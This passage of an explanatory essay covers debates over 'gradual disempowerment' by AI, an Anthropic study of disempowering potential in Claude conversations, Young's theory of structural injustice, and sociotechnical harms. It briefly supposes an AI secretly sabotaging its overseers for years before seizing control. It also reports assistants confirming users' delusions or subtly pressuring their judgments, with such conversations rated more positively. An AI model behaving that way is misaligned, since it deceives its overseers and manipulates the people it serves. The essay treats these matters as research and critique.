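3. It is what critics of capitalism already complain about, although governments could abandon people too.
4. It is part of a "meta-crisis", a supposed common cause behind the world's crises, which Krueger describes as poor collective decision-making.
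5. Information technology favours whatever people can measure, makes mass persuasion easier and concentrates power.
6. It is evolution, in which those who hand more power to AI outcompete those who don't.
7. There is no natural limit to handing over decisions, because AI may be too useful to refuse even if nobody trusts it.
8. It is an example of "Moloch", a name from a well-known essay on failures of coordination. Krueger uses it for the way people pursue means, such as money, until they lose sight of their ends.
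9. It lies on a spectrum with scenarios in which AI suddenly seizes power.
10. People lose their skills because they rely on AI.

Krueger calls the second point basically the main argument of the paper. The sixth, seventh and eighth points add reasons why competition would make gradual disempowerment hard to stop.

The fifth makes the concept much broader. Krueger notes that it doesn't require clever AI, and that one could say advertising, corporate media and money in politics are already disempowering people. He finds it unclear how far back the process would then go. But Kulveit and co-authors' third claim is about systems that stop needing human labour and thought, and a lobbyist who persuades a politician hasn't replaced human labour or thought. If the phrase covers both, evidence that lobbying works might look like evidence that humanity is being displaced.

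Krueger has doubts about the tenth, since he doesn't see how losing skills necessarily leads to total disempowerment. Others include it anyway. Collins's *A gradual disempowerment reading list* includes a survey in which office workers who had more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking. On its own, this finding concerns what individuals can do rather than whether anyone needs them to do it, but it could matter to the thesis if it meant that voters or officials could no longer supervise AI.

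The interview summary also makes a stronger claim than the paper. It says that AI able to do all human work "inevitably leads to" gradual disempowerment, while the paper calls this a substantial risk and says that it is still possible to intervene.

Krueger also compares AI to a button that pays a million dollars but has a 1% chance of destroying the world each time someone presses it. After 69 presses, the world would more likely than not be gone. One reader replied that if AI systems were pressing such buttons, people would call it a safety problem and try to take away the systems' power, yet when humans press them, the proposed answer is to keep humans in power. The reader agreed with much of what Krueger wrote, but saw many of these problems as failures to make humans safe. On that view, preserving human influence would do little good unless people also learned to use it better.

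### Should people stop using it?

In the post *Consider Tabooing Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asks people to be more careful with the phrase. He worries that writers use it for any scenario in which humans lose power slowly, while readers think of the specific argument in the paper. He suggests "disempowerment which is gradual" for the broader idea.

For example, an AI system might secretly sabotage its overseers for eight years and then take control. Humans would have lost power gradually, but this is close to the kind of takeover that Kulveit and co-authors contrast with their own scenario. The two scenarios also call for different remedies. Better tests for deception might catch such a system, but they would do little about companies that replace their staff with honest AI.

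One reader objected that such clarifications might never end, since one person may think five years is gradual and another ten, or one may mean a complete loss of power and the other a significant one. "Disempowerment" is ambiguous even without "gradual". *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, by the philosopher Bales, distinguishes several senses in which a takeover could disempower humanity. Greenblatt accepted that communication is never perfect, but he was worried about a "conflationary alliance", in which people seem to agree because they use the same word for different things. This is a good reason for the request, because if a hundred researchers say they are worried about gradual disempowerment and only thirty mean the argument in the paper, a government could badly misjudge how much support that argument has.

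Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, has a more political objection. He predicts that people will misuse the term to justify work that wouldn't help with much more powerful systems. He thinks this happened with the writings of Paul Christiano, who described slower and less dramatic routes to catastrophe than many earlier authors. In Ngo's view, Christiano's ideas were valuable, but they also gave researchers at AI companies an excuse to do less ambitious work and call it safety work.

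Kulveit replied that this mostly didn't match his experience. He pointed out that Ngo's preferred label, "understanding power", names a field of study, while "gradual disempowerment" names a process, so anyone who avoids the name has to invent another one or stop thinking about the process. He also didn't think the idea was convenient for people who want to justify routine work at an AI company. He said some of them dislike it because it distracts from helping the "good" company win.

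Ngo answered that he wouldn't expect much misuse yet, because the people now interested in the idea are mostly sincere. He expected it later, from people who are uncomfortable talking about an AI takeover but still want to belong to the AI safety community. He also softened his position, saying he would avoid the phrase as a label for a group of people or ideas but would use it for the specific threat. Kulveit had already said that he and his co-authors call their broader research "Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria", so by the end they differed less about how to use the phrase than about how other people would use it. Neither offered much evidence for his prediction beyond personal experience and Christiano's case.

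Others in the discussion feared a different misuse, in which people who mainly care about present-day harms would take over the term and draw attention away from existential risk. Kasirzadeh would probably worry less about this, since she thinks some present-day harms can contribute to existential risk.

### Disempowerment in a conversation

In January 2026, researchers from Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, published *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) with Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, two of Kulveit's co-authors. The study examines what they call situational disempowerment. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

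They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, which distorts her beliefs. It might subtly pressure her into putting economic needs first, which distorts her judgment. Or it might misstate her view in a public comment she asked it to write.

It is rarely possible to tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for such distortion. They analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the potential for distortion in the rest from none to severe. They also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred, such as a user writing that they regretted sending a message the AI had drafted.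 Two rates in the table are rounded as in BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats*.

| Type | Severe example | Severe potential | Signs that it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | About 1 in 1,300 conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgment distortion | The user trusts only the AI's moral judgment | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 | None found |
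| Action distortion | The user leaves decisions in many areas of life to the AI | About 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

The last column also includes cases of moderate potential, which is why more conversations showed signs of distorted action than had severe potential for it.

These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Among the conversations they studied, about 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

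In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of positive ratings than average. A company that trained its model only to please users could therefore make the problem worse. In the same data, the potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the cause is unclear. One possible explanation is that users complain less about simple failures as models improve, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the data.

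There is reason to be cautious about the exact figures. The study covers only one company's assistant, and another of the company's own models did the rating. In a validation test, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. Because severe cases are so rare, small errors could greatly change the results. If the model wrongly labelled one in 2,000 conversations as severe reality distortion, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the reported total. On the other hand, the researchers could see only one conversation at a time, so they would have missed anyone who regretted a decision a week later. They think their figures for distortion that actually occurred are probably a lower bound.

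The study doesn't measure gradual disempowerment in Kulveit and co-authors' sense. Sharma and colleagues say that a person can be empowered in any situation, even as a prisoner with little freedom. By their definition, someone who had lost her job, her savings and any influence over her government could still be fully empowered, as long as she understood her position and acted on her own values. A president who believed a chatbot's conspiracy theories would be situationally disempowered, even while still commanding an army.

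Sharma and colleagues describe the societal scenario as more permanent, structural and pervasive than situational disempowerment, and suggest one way the two could be connected. Before AI replaces people entirely, people who work with AI may outcompete those who work without it. If the people who work with AI are situationally disempowered, an increasing amount of important work may stop reflecting human values even though humans still have the jobs. The study doesn't test this because it can't follow what happens to people's work outside the chat.

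Its definition also differs from the loss of skills in Krueger's list. Sharma and colleagues don't consider people disempowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. They write that their concept concerns outcomes, not capacities. Anthropic's announcement of the study is less precise and describes disempowering interactions as ones that reduce people's "ability" to form accurate beliefs and act on their values. A person who accepts one false claim from a chatbot fits the study's definition but not necessarily the announcement's, because they may be as capable as ever of checking the next claim.

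### An older meaning of empowerment

Activists and development workers used the term "empowerment" long before AI researchers wrote about disempowerment. In *Taking the Power out of Empowerment*, Srilatha Batliwala, a women's rights activist, traces the idea back centuries and says women's movements adopted it from the 1970s onwards. For them, empowerment meant challenging the deepest structures of social power, so that people in subordinate positions gained power they had never had. By the late 1990s, she argues, it had become a buzzword. In India, she writes, state policy narrowed the idea, programmes that had pursued it lost their funding, and microfinance (small loans to poor people) and political quotas took its place.

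This history gives Ngo's prediction some support by showing that a demanding idea can lose its content as it becomes popular. But the change Batliwala describes came largely through state policy and funding, and the idea of gradual disempowerment has so far attracted little of either.

The older meaning also has a different starting point, because the women's movements objected to how people shared influence, while Kulveit and co-authors ask whether humans will keep the influence they have now. Suppose a government reserves farm work for humans. This would help to preserve human influence over the economy, and a landless woman who works in the fields would keep her job, but she would still have a low wage and depend on the landowner. If an AI assistant instead taught her and the other workers their legal rights and they won a share of the land, they would gain power at the landowner's expense.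 The women's movements would have called that empowerment, but humanity as a whole might have no more influence than before.

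## What does "structural injustice" mean in political philosophy?

A landless farm worker may earn the legal wage, deal only with people who obey the law, and still depend on one landowner all her life. Political philosophers call her condition a structural injustice if ordinary social processes keep a whole group of people in it while others benefit. The most influential account is by the political theorist Iris Marion Young. She developed it in lectures and articles, including *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2006), and in her book *Responsibility for Justice*, which was unfinished when she died in 2006 and was published in 2011.

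### Sandy's search for a flat

Young's main example is a fictional single mother called Sandy, who has two children and works as a sales clerk in a suburban shopping mall. In the version in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (Young 2003), a developer buys the run-down building where Sandy rents and plans to turn it into flats for sale. Sandy already spends more than three hours a day commuting by bus, so she looks for a home closer to the mall.

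Most homes there are family houses, and the few flats are very expensive. Almost everything she can afford would mean another long bus journey, so she uses her savings for a down payment on a car. She applies for a housing subsidy, but the wait is about two years. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom flat 45 minutes' drive from work, where the children will share the bedroom and she will sleep in the living room. Then she learns that the deposit is three months' rent. Such deposits are typical, but she has spent her savings on the car and now faces homelessness.

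Nobody in the story cheats Sandy, and one agent goes out of his way to arrange viewings for her. Young argues that Sandy's situation isn't bad luck either, as being struck by lightning would be. A city that leaves housing to the market and has no large-scale non-profit building will predictably have too few decent homes that people like Sandy can afford. Young considers Sandy's situation an injustice because it has social causes.

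Social causes alone don't make a problem unjust. A baker who loses customers to a better baker has a problem with social causes, but few people would call it unjust. Young (2005), in a shorter version of *Responsibility and Global Justice*, gives a fuller definition. Structural injustice exists when the combined effect of what people do within institutions puts large categories of people under a systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities. The same combined effect also enables others to dominate or gives them abundant resources. The baker's loss doesn't fit this definition unless it is part of a wider pattern.

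In her book, Young accepts that Sandy's own choices contributed to her difficulties, since she could have trained for a better job before having children. But Young considers this largely irrelevant, because her concern is whether anyone should be in such a vulnerable position. If Sandy had trained as a nurse, someone else would probably be in that position.

### Social positions and structures

A social position is a person's place in relation to other people, such as tenant, landlord or planning official, and it affects their options. Young takes the idea from the sociologist Peter Blau, who described society as a space of connected positions. The head of a planning board also faces constraints, but Sandy experiences the housing market mostly as limits on what she can do.

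Young takes from Anthony Giddens, another sociologist, the idea that structures are "rules and resources" that people keep in existence by using them when they act, rather than objects separate from people. For example, Sandy wants to live in the suburbs partly because of her job, but also because many people consider suburbs more comfortable than city centres. When families act on this belief, suburbs get better schools and shops, while some city neighbourhoods lose residents and money. This makes the belief more accurate, and Sandy can't afford the places that she, like many others, has learned to prefer.

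Young thinks this account alone makes structures sound too much like the product of deliberate action. She therefore adds two ideas from the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre. One is that past actions leave physical traces that limit what people can do later. For example, a railway route chosen decades ago still affects which jobs people can reach from their homes. The other is that many separate actions can have a combined result that nobody wanted.

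Young says readers may replace "structural" with "systemic" if this helps them follow her argument. She avoids calling the housing market a "system" because the word suggests something more unified and clearly bounded than she has in mind.

### Structural violence and other earlier ideas

The Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung wrote about "structural violence" in 1969. He defined violence as anything that keeps people's physical and mental lives below what is possible for them. In his view, a death from tuberculosis today is violence if the medicine exists, but one in the eighteenth century was not, because hardly anyone could have prevented it. He called violence structural when no identifiable person commits it.

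Galtung also called structural violence "social injustice", and he was mostly thinking of unequal power and resources. But his basic comparison is between the lives people have and the lives they could have, so in principle structural violence could harm a whole population equally. Young's definition requires that some people be at risk while others gain. Most of her work concerns who should act to correct the injustice, which Galtung's comparison doesn't answer.

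American activists were developing similar ideas. Estlund notes that Stokely Carmichael and Charles Hamilton introduced the term "institutional racism" in their book *Black Power* a few years before "structural injustice" appeared in the *New York Times*. In an earlier essay, *Five Faces of Oppression*, Young credits the left-wing movements of the 1960s and 1970s with broadening the meaning of "oppression" from the rule of a tyrant to include disadvantages that come from the everyday practices of a well-intentioned liberal society.

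### Two models of responsibility

Courts usually hold people responsible for a harm if they caused it voluntarily and knew what they were doing. Young calls this the liability model. She also includes strict liability, in which someone must pay for damage they neither intended nor could control.

The model doesn't work well for Sandy's case. One could blame the landlord who sold the building, but landlords have no legal or ordinary moral duty to find their tenants a new home. One could also blame the young professionals who want to live in the centre, since their demand gives investors a reason to convert old buildings. But nobody can show that a particular purchase led to Sandy's eviction.

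Young therefore proposes a second model, the social connection model, in which everyone whose actions contribute to the processes behind an injustice shares responsibility for changing those processes, even if they are not to blame for the result. She still calls liability indispensable.

| | Liability model | Social connection model |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The culprits, which usually clears everyone else | Everyone who takes part, even if some are also guilty of crimes |
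| What is wrong | A departure from normal conditions | The normal conditions themselves |
| Main concern | What someone did in the past | What people should change in the future |
| How people hold it | Separately | Together with others |
| How they discharge it | By accepting punishment or paying compensation | By joining others in collective action |

Young applies both models to the clothing industry. A factory manager who hires thugs to beat his workers is guilty under the liability model and should be punished. But he is only one part of a long supply chain. The American retailer J.C. Penney, for example, had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. A supplier may pay low wages because its competitors do, and Young expects that for every factory that closes, two more will probably open elsewhere. A single shopper who refuses to buy the clothes won't change conditions either. Retailers,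 shoppers and governments need to act together, for instance by helping workers form unions.

The workers share this responsibility, since they have the strongest interest in change and know the factories best. The social connection model doesn't blame them for the injustice, but the responsibility can still be a heavy burden. Workers who try to organise may lose their jobs or even their lives, and Young accepts that they often can't succeed without support from people who are better off.

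Most people take part in more unjust processes than they could ever work to change. In the 2011 book, Young gives four considerations for deciding what to do:

- Power, or how much someone can influence the process. A planning official can do more about Sandy's problem than another tenant can.
- Privilege. People who benefit from the injustice can usually change their habits without serious hardship.
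- Interest. Sandy has more reason to want change than a homeowner does, and she may see more quickly why a proposal won't work.
- Collective ability, or how well people can mobilise others. A tenants' association that already has a thousand members can start tomorrow.

The 2003 lecture lists "connection" instead of collective ability. Connection explains why a person has any responsibility, while the other considerations help determine how much the person should do and about what.

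In *Structural Responsibility*, Marin agrees that people in different positions have different responsibilities, but disagrees that this is because of how much they benefit or how much influence they have. In her view, people have the power to change structures because those structures have made them the agents they are. Marin's chapter in the collection by Browne and McKeown uses the example of Rosa Parks, who refused to give up her bus seat under racial segregation. Parks held no office and would probably not have been counted among the powerful beforehand, but her act succeeded because a sympathetic public understood it as a demand for equality.

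### Does Young excuse past failures?

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects to the model in her foreword to Young's book. She argues that someone who has a responsibility and fails to meet it in time is guilty of that failure. If responsibility always concerns the future, she objects, the failure never counts against anyone.

Christian Barry and Luara Ferracioli develop a similar objection in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*. They imagine a country that can't afford to improve its workers' conditions because it has wasted money on its army. If responsibility depends on present capacity, other countries that managed their money better must pay a larger share. Young's model may also encourage delay, since people who ignore an injustice for twenty years are no more accountable than if they had just heard of it. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* similarly argues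 that the model plays down the American people's guilt for continuing the Iraq war by re-electing George W. Bush.

A defender of Young can reply that she never wanted to replace liability. A city council that had money for new homes and did nothing for twenty years may be guilty of neglecting the housing shortage even if it didn't create it. According to Risse, Young also says that others may criticise people who do too little. Barry and Ferracioli expect this kind of reply and say it would bring her view much closer to the liability model. They are right, but this seems a minor concession, since she always meant people to use both models.

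The reply works better for the council than for individuals. Young lets people choose which injustices to work on and how, so a woman who campaigned against sweatshops but did nothing about housing has not obviously failed. Someone who had done nothing about any injustice would be easier to criticise.

Young also avoids blame on practical grounds, because people who feel accused tend to make excuses or accuse someone else. Barry and Ferracioli reply that the campaign against sweatshops succeeded partly by blaming companies such as Nike, and that this made shoppers more willing to act. This one campaign shows that blame can mobilise people, but not that it usually does.

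Barry and Ferracioli also object to Young's account of what it means to cause a harm. She assumes that people are liable only if the harm would not have happened, or would have been smaller, without them. In their counterexample, Alice and Helen each light a fire big enough to burn down Tony's house, and the fires join and destroy it. The house would still have burned down if only one of them had lit a fire, but the law would hold both liable.

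### Do powerful people keep some injustices going?

Maeve McKeown, who co-edited *What Is Structural Injustice?*, thinks that Young and many of her followers pay too little attention to power. In her chapter, which Browne and McKeown summarise, she distinguishes three types of structural injustice. In the "pure" type, nobody intended or could have foreseen the injustice, and nobody can remedy it. In the "avoidable" type, powerful agents could foresee it and could remedy it but don't. In the "deliberate" type, powerful agents actively keep it going because they benefit.

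McKeown counts homelessness as avoidable and sweatshops as deliberate. If she is right, someone could have done a lot about the injustice in each of Young's two main examples. Barry and Ferracioli argue that Sandy's problem is largely the result of bad political choices, because politicians decide how much to spend on social housing and whether investors may leave flats empty. This contradicts the view that the Blog of the APA's *State Mediated Structural Injustice* (2025) attributes to Young, which is that no single person, company or law was a major factor.

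McKeown traces the mistake to Giddens. If structures exist only because everyone keeps reproducing them, we can easily overlook that some people control them far more than others do. She prefers to treat structures and the people within them as separate things that affect each other.

Young recognized the role of power, writing in 2003 that powerful people often have an interest in keeping things as they are and that others need to pressure them. She also wrote that states must be blamed for allowing sweatshops. Her defenders can therefore say that she already held the powerful responsible through the liability model, and that McKeown has moved some of their conduct into the definition of structural injustice.

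This is partly a dispute about a word. Sankaran (2021), in *"Structural Injustice" as an analytical tool*, uses the term for injustices that nobody can attribute to particular actions by bad actors. By this definition, a deliberate structural injustice is a contradiction. Jude Browne, McKeown's co-editor, also thinks untraceability could be a defining feature of the concept. She considers how an injustice can change from structural to fault-based and back, rather than dividing structural injustice into types. Suppose researchers discover that a city's housing shortage comes mainly from one planning rule, and the council knowingly keeps the rule. McKeown could call the shortage an avoidable structural injustice and Browne might say it has become a fault-based one, but both could hold the council responsible.

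Neither definition settles whether the council could really have ended the shortage, though McKeown's types at least encourage people to investigate. But the boundary between avoidable and deliberate injustice is hard to draw. Bufacchi (2024), in *Where is the injustice in structural injustice?*, argues that McKeown hasn't analysed intention closely enough. One clothing company might lobby a government to keep the minimum wage low, while another buys from the cheapest factory and knows why it is cheap. Both benefit from the injustice and know about it, but only the first clearly acts to preserve it. Bufacchi also objects that McKeown takes the meaning of "injustice" for granted and equates power with domination.

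### Structural injustice and AI

Researchers who want to make AI fairer often look for a mathematical measure of fairness, such as whether a model makes mistakes equally often for different groups. Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, argues that such measures generally rely on ideals of distributive justice, which concern how much of something each person or group gets. She thinks these measures leave out structural injustice as Young understood it, and proposes a broader approach called "responsible algorithmic fairness".

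A landlord's computer can show what the measures leave out. A model predicts which applicants will fall behind with their rent, and the landlord rejects those it flags. It assesses 1,000 applicants from each of two neighbourhoods. People in Southside have lower wages and less in savings than people in Northside, because the main employer left decades ago, so more of them will miss payments. In both groups the model flags 80% of the applicants who would fall behind and wrongly flags 10% of those who would pay on time. (The figures are made up.)

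| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Would fall behind | 100 | 300 |
| Of these, rejected | 80 | 240 |
| Would pay on time | 900 | 700 |
| Of these, rejected | 90 | 70 |
| Total rejected | 170 | 310 |

The error rates are equal, but the landlord rejects 31% of applicants from Southside and 17% from Northside. A model that made no errors would widen the gap, because it would reject 30% and 10%. It also wouldn't help someone who can't pay the rent because the only jobs nearby pay too little.

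Equal error rates are still worth having. If the model had wrongly rejected 20% of reliable payers from Southside instead of 10%, another 70 people would have missed out on a flat. The landlord could also accept the same share of applicants from each neighbourhood, which might be fairer. But this would only change who gets the flats. It wouldn't raise wages in Southside or add homes to the city. The rejected applicants may have to live further from work and spend more on travel, which leaves them with less money for rent the next time they apply.

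In *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society* (2022), Lin and Chen apply the concept to AI in healthcare. They argue that AI bias is a form of structural injustice when AI systems interact with other social factors and make existing inequalities worse. They use this idea to explain what is morally wrong with the bias, who is responsible for dealing with it and what fairness should aim at. The condition that AI makes inequalities worse is important. If the landlord rejected the same people before using the model, the model may have added nothing to the injustice, although it would still be part of how the injustice works.

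Johannes Himmelreich and Désirée Lim go beyond bias and recommend structural injustice as a basis for governing AI in general. They divide the concept into an explanation of how social structures produce an outcome and a theory of justice by which to judge it. They leave open how far AI is itself part of the structure of society, which affects what governments should regulate. If one landlord uses a model to screen tenants, it is his tool, but if every landlord in the city uses it, its criteria for a good tenant become part of the structure that everyone who rents there has to live with.

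Naudts (2024) applies Young's ideas to digital technology more widely, with particular attention to who gets a say. He proposes institutions and procedures that would let people communicate their needs and experiences and be heard. An applicant from Southside might then be able to challenge both her own result and how the landlord uses the model.

More recent research on AI describes such injustices without always using the term. In the 2025 welfare scenario by Darius and colleagues, officials could keep a whole group under suspicion for years, which would come close to Young's definition.

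### A judgement about the present

The term "structural injustice" includes a moral judgement, so two people can agree on every fact about Southside and still disagree about whether it suffers one. One may believe that a society owes everyone a decent home, and the other that it owes people only fair rules. More data about the model's errors wouldn't settle their disagreement. Young says in her 2003 lecture that some people may contest the claim that Sandy suffers an injustice, and that she will assume it for the rest of the lecture.

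Young's concept of structural injustice applies to groups in unequal positions. A change that left everyone on earth equally powerless would be a catastrophe, and Kulveit and co-authors would call it disempowerment. But it wouldn't be a structural injustice unless some people gained from it, or at least kept resources or power that others lost.

Identifying a structural injustice also doesn't require a forecast. The threat in Young's definition is already part of Sandy's life, though the mention of a threat may make it look like a definition of risk. It makes her spend her savings on a car and put both children in one bedroom. If a friend lends her the deposit the next morning, she will never be homeless and a count of homeless people will not include her, but the next tenant without savings will face the same rents and deposit.

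## What does "sociotechnical harm" mean?

A landlord's screening model can push applicants from a poor neighbourhood further from their jobs even when it makes no errors. Many researchers would call this a sociotechnical harm, because it depends on the applicants' low wages as well as on the model.

The word "sociotechnical" reached AI research by two routes. One runs from a study of British coal mines to system safety, a branch of engineering concerned with accidents in complex systems. The other runs through science and technology studies to research on fair algorithms. People in both traditions think testing a machine on its own is not enough, but they look for different problems in its surroundings.

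### From coal mines to system safety

Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, of the Tavistock Institute in London, published a study of British coal mining in 1951. Miners had traditionally worked in small, self-organised groups that did the whole job of getting coal. The mechanised "longwall" method divided the job among large shifts with narrow tasks, so a delay on one shift disrupted the next. Trist and Bamforth found that the new method had broken up the groups miners relied on underground, and linked this to stress, absenteeism and disappointing output. Researchers at the institute came to call the combination of machines and working arrangements a sociotechnical system, and argued for designing the two together.

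In a 1997 article, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen applied similar thinking to accidents. He described safety as the responsibility of a whole hierarchy, from lawmakers and regulators down to the people who operate the machines. Pressure to save money and effort gradually pushes everyday work towards the limits of what is safe. Each decision may be sensible in its own setting, but together they may still cause an accident.

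The American engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a property of the entire arrangement of people, rules and machines. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies her work to AI. In Leveson's account, accidents happen when nothing effectively enforces the constraints that keep such an arrangement safe. A constraint can be a physical barrier, a regulation or a workplace culture in which people report problems. The person or machine controlling a process needs a goal that includes these constraints, a way to act, feedback, and an accurate model of the process.

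In May 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, hit a lorry that was crossing a highway in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. The NTSB found that Tesla had not designed Autopilot to recognise a crossing lorry, that it couldn't do so, and that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. The crash could therefore happen without any part breaking. In Leveson's terms, the car lacked feedback about the danger, and Brown may have had too optimistic a model of what the car could detect. Tesla could prevent similar crashes with better sensors, but also by limiting where people can use Autopilot or by checking that they are watching the road.

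### Five abstraction traps

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) took the word "sociotechnical" from science and technology studies. They were writing for computer scientists who wanted to build fairer models. Computer scientists learn to use abstraction, which means treating a program as a black box with inputs and outputs and ignoring its surroundings. This makes code easy to reuse. But Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as criminal justice, and not of the tools inside them. They describe five mistakes, which they call traps, that people make when they forget this.

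| Trap | The mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Leaving out part of the system that determines whether the outcome is fair | A developer tests a tool that scores defendants but ignores the judges who decide what to do with the scores |
| Portability | Moving a solution to a social setting that it doesn't suit | A developer uses one method to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and poor job performance |
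| Formalism | Reducing a social idea to a formula | A company treats one numerical test as the whole meaning of discrimination |
| Ripple effect | Overlooking how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people around it | Judges pay less attention to facts that the tool doesn't score |
| Solutionism | Overlooking the possibility that the best solution isn't technological | A court buys a prediction tool when simple reminders might bring more defendants to their hearings |

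UNICEF's *Common traps to avoid when building AI systems* turns the traps into questions for developers. One question under solutionism is which values might suffer because nobody can quantify them.

An invented example shows the framing trap. Suppose a tool wrongly recommends jail before trial for 100 of 1,000 harmless defendants in each of two groups, so its error rate is the same for both. If judges overrule 50 of these recommendations in one group and only 10 in the other, 50 harmless people from the first group go to jail and 90 from the second. The developer's promise of equal error rates holds for the tool's recommendations but not for the court's decisions. Selbst and colleagues cite research showing that real judges don't consistently follow such recommendations.

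The formalism trap is defining a social concept such as fairness mathematically and leaving out part of what it means. Under an American guideline, a company's hiring looks suspicious if one group's success rate is less than 80% of another's. If 30% of male applicants and 21% of female applicants get jobs, the ratio is 70%. But this is only the first step in a legal argument. The employer can then try to show that its selection test was relevant to the job, and the applicants can try to show that the employer refused an equally effective test that discriminated less. A programmer who defined fairness as meeting the 80% threshold would leave out most of this argument.

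Avoiding the portability trap could take a lot of work. Selbst and colleagues argue that even two courts may have different concerns about fairness, so a tool that suits one may need substantial changes for the other. Much of the appeal of software is that it can be reused without such changes.

### A taxonomy of sociotechnical harms

In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) define harms from algorithmic systems as "adverse lived experiences" that result from using these systems in the world. They attribute these harms to the way technical components interact with power in society, and sort them into five categories.

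| Category | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system reinforces unjust beliefs about social groups | An image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns mostly pictures of Black women |
| Allocative | A system withholds opportunities or resources from disadvantaged groups | Advertisers target housing advertisements by race, so some people see fewer homes |
| Quality of service | A system works worse for some groups | Speech recognition gets about 35 in 100 words wrong for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers |
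| Interpersonal | A system damages relations between people, or a person's sense of self and control | A woman leaves a controlling partner, then finds that someone else is connected to her car through its app |
| Societal | Systems increase inequality or destabilise society | Automated accounts spread propaganda and make an opinion look more popular than it is |

To build the taxonomy, Shelby and colleagues searched a large database of computing research for phrases such as "algorithmic harm" and found 85 articles after removing duplicates. They added 125 sources from citations, professional organisations and their own networks, then excluded 38, which left 172. Two researchers independently recorded how each source described harm. The team then grouped the descriptions and refined the groups three times. They stopped looking for sources when new ones produced no new themes.

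The categories partly reflect this method. "Representational harm" and "allocative harm" were among the search phrases, and unsurprisingly both became categories. The team took these two and quality of service from earlier research on responsible AI, then developed the interpersonal and societal categories while sorting the remaining themes. Those last two categories contain 134 of the 169 initial themes reported across all five, so the three with the clearest definitions cover only about a fifth.

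Shelby and colleagues list collisions under damage to health and well-being, which they classify as an interpersonal harm. By this classification, Elaine Herzberg's death in the Uber crash was an interpersonal harm, although nobody had used the car against her. Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between categories are unclear and that one system can cause several kinds of harm. They also warn that their sources mostly reflect Eurocentric views, that they didn't survey the work of community campaigners, and that any taxonomy can distract people from harms it leaves out.

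The first three categories are defined partly by inequality. A speech recogniser that misheard everyone equally often wouldn't cause a quality-of-service harm, though it would be a bad product. Young's definition of structural injustice similarly requires some groups to be worse off than others. Societal harms are broader, since pollution or misinformation can affect everyone.

This attention to inequality affects what people think should be done. DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein write in *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power* that researchers increasingly think reducing algorithmic harm requires addressing power structures, and that the people who control algorithmic systems rarely consult the people those systems hurt. On this view, a company that fixed its speech recogniser without asking Black users what bothered them might solve the wrong problem.

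### Testing more than the model

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) draws on Leveson and Selbst. It divides the evaluation of AI systems that produce text, images, audio or video into three layers, and uses misinformation to show how the layers differ.

The capability layer covers the system and its technical parts, so an evaluator might measure how often the system produces false statements. The human interaction layer covers what happens when people use it, such as whether they believe the statements and whether a warning label helps. The systemic impact layer covers effects on the wider systems around it, such as whether people lose trust in the news. That may depend on whether a country has fact-checking institutions that people trust.

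"Systemic" in this framework means that the effects reach society, the economy, the natural environment or a smaller system such as a clinic. An effect can be systemic without causing a collapse, and the model needn't be among the most capable. Some systemic effects are too small to notice in a single conversation. For example, if an assistant nudges a million students towards the same few arguments, their essays may become much more alike, even if each one is fine.

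Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of in October 2023. Most were at the capability layer, 75% tested text output, and none tested video. Even among the 83 evaluations of representational harms, 17% covered bias about occupations and two genders, while age, religion, disability and social class got little attention. These figures are three years old and were never complete, so they don't describe the situation today. The framework is still in use. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper about disagreement among people who label data for AI, presents the same three layers.

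One practical reason for the imbalance is that a developer can count false answers before releasing a model, but nobody can observe the model's effect on public trust until people have used it for a while. Weidinger and colleagues suggest relying on forecasts and comparable technologies until then. They say the layers don't have to come in a fixed order, but the evidence for systemic impact will usually come last.

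### Can a model be safe by itself?

In February 2025, a week after the *International AI Safety Report* appeared, Dobbe (2025) published a response based on system safety, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*. The report's glossary defined a system as AI models combined with components such as user interfaces and content filters, and safety as avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe objects that its definition of a system leaves out users and the organisations around them, and that its definition of safety is mostly about what models produce.

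His main complaint is that people confuse the reliability of a model with the safety of the system it is used in. An accurate facial recognition system can do great harm if a government uses it to persecute a minority. AI weather forecasts in aviation can be wrong without endangering anyone, because pilots get updated measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes.

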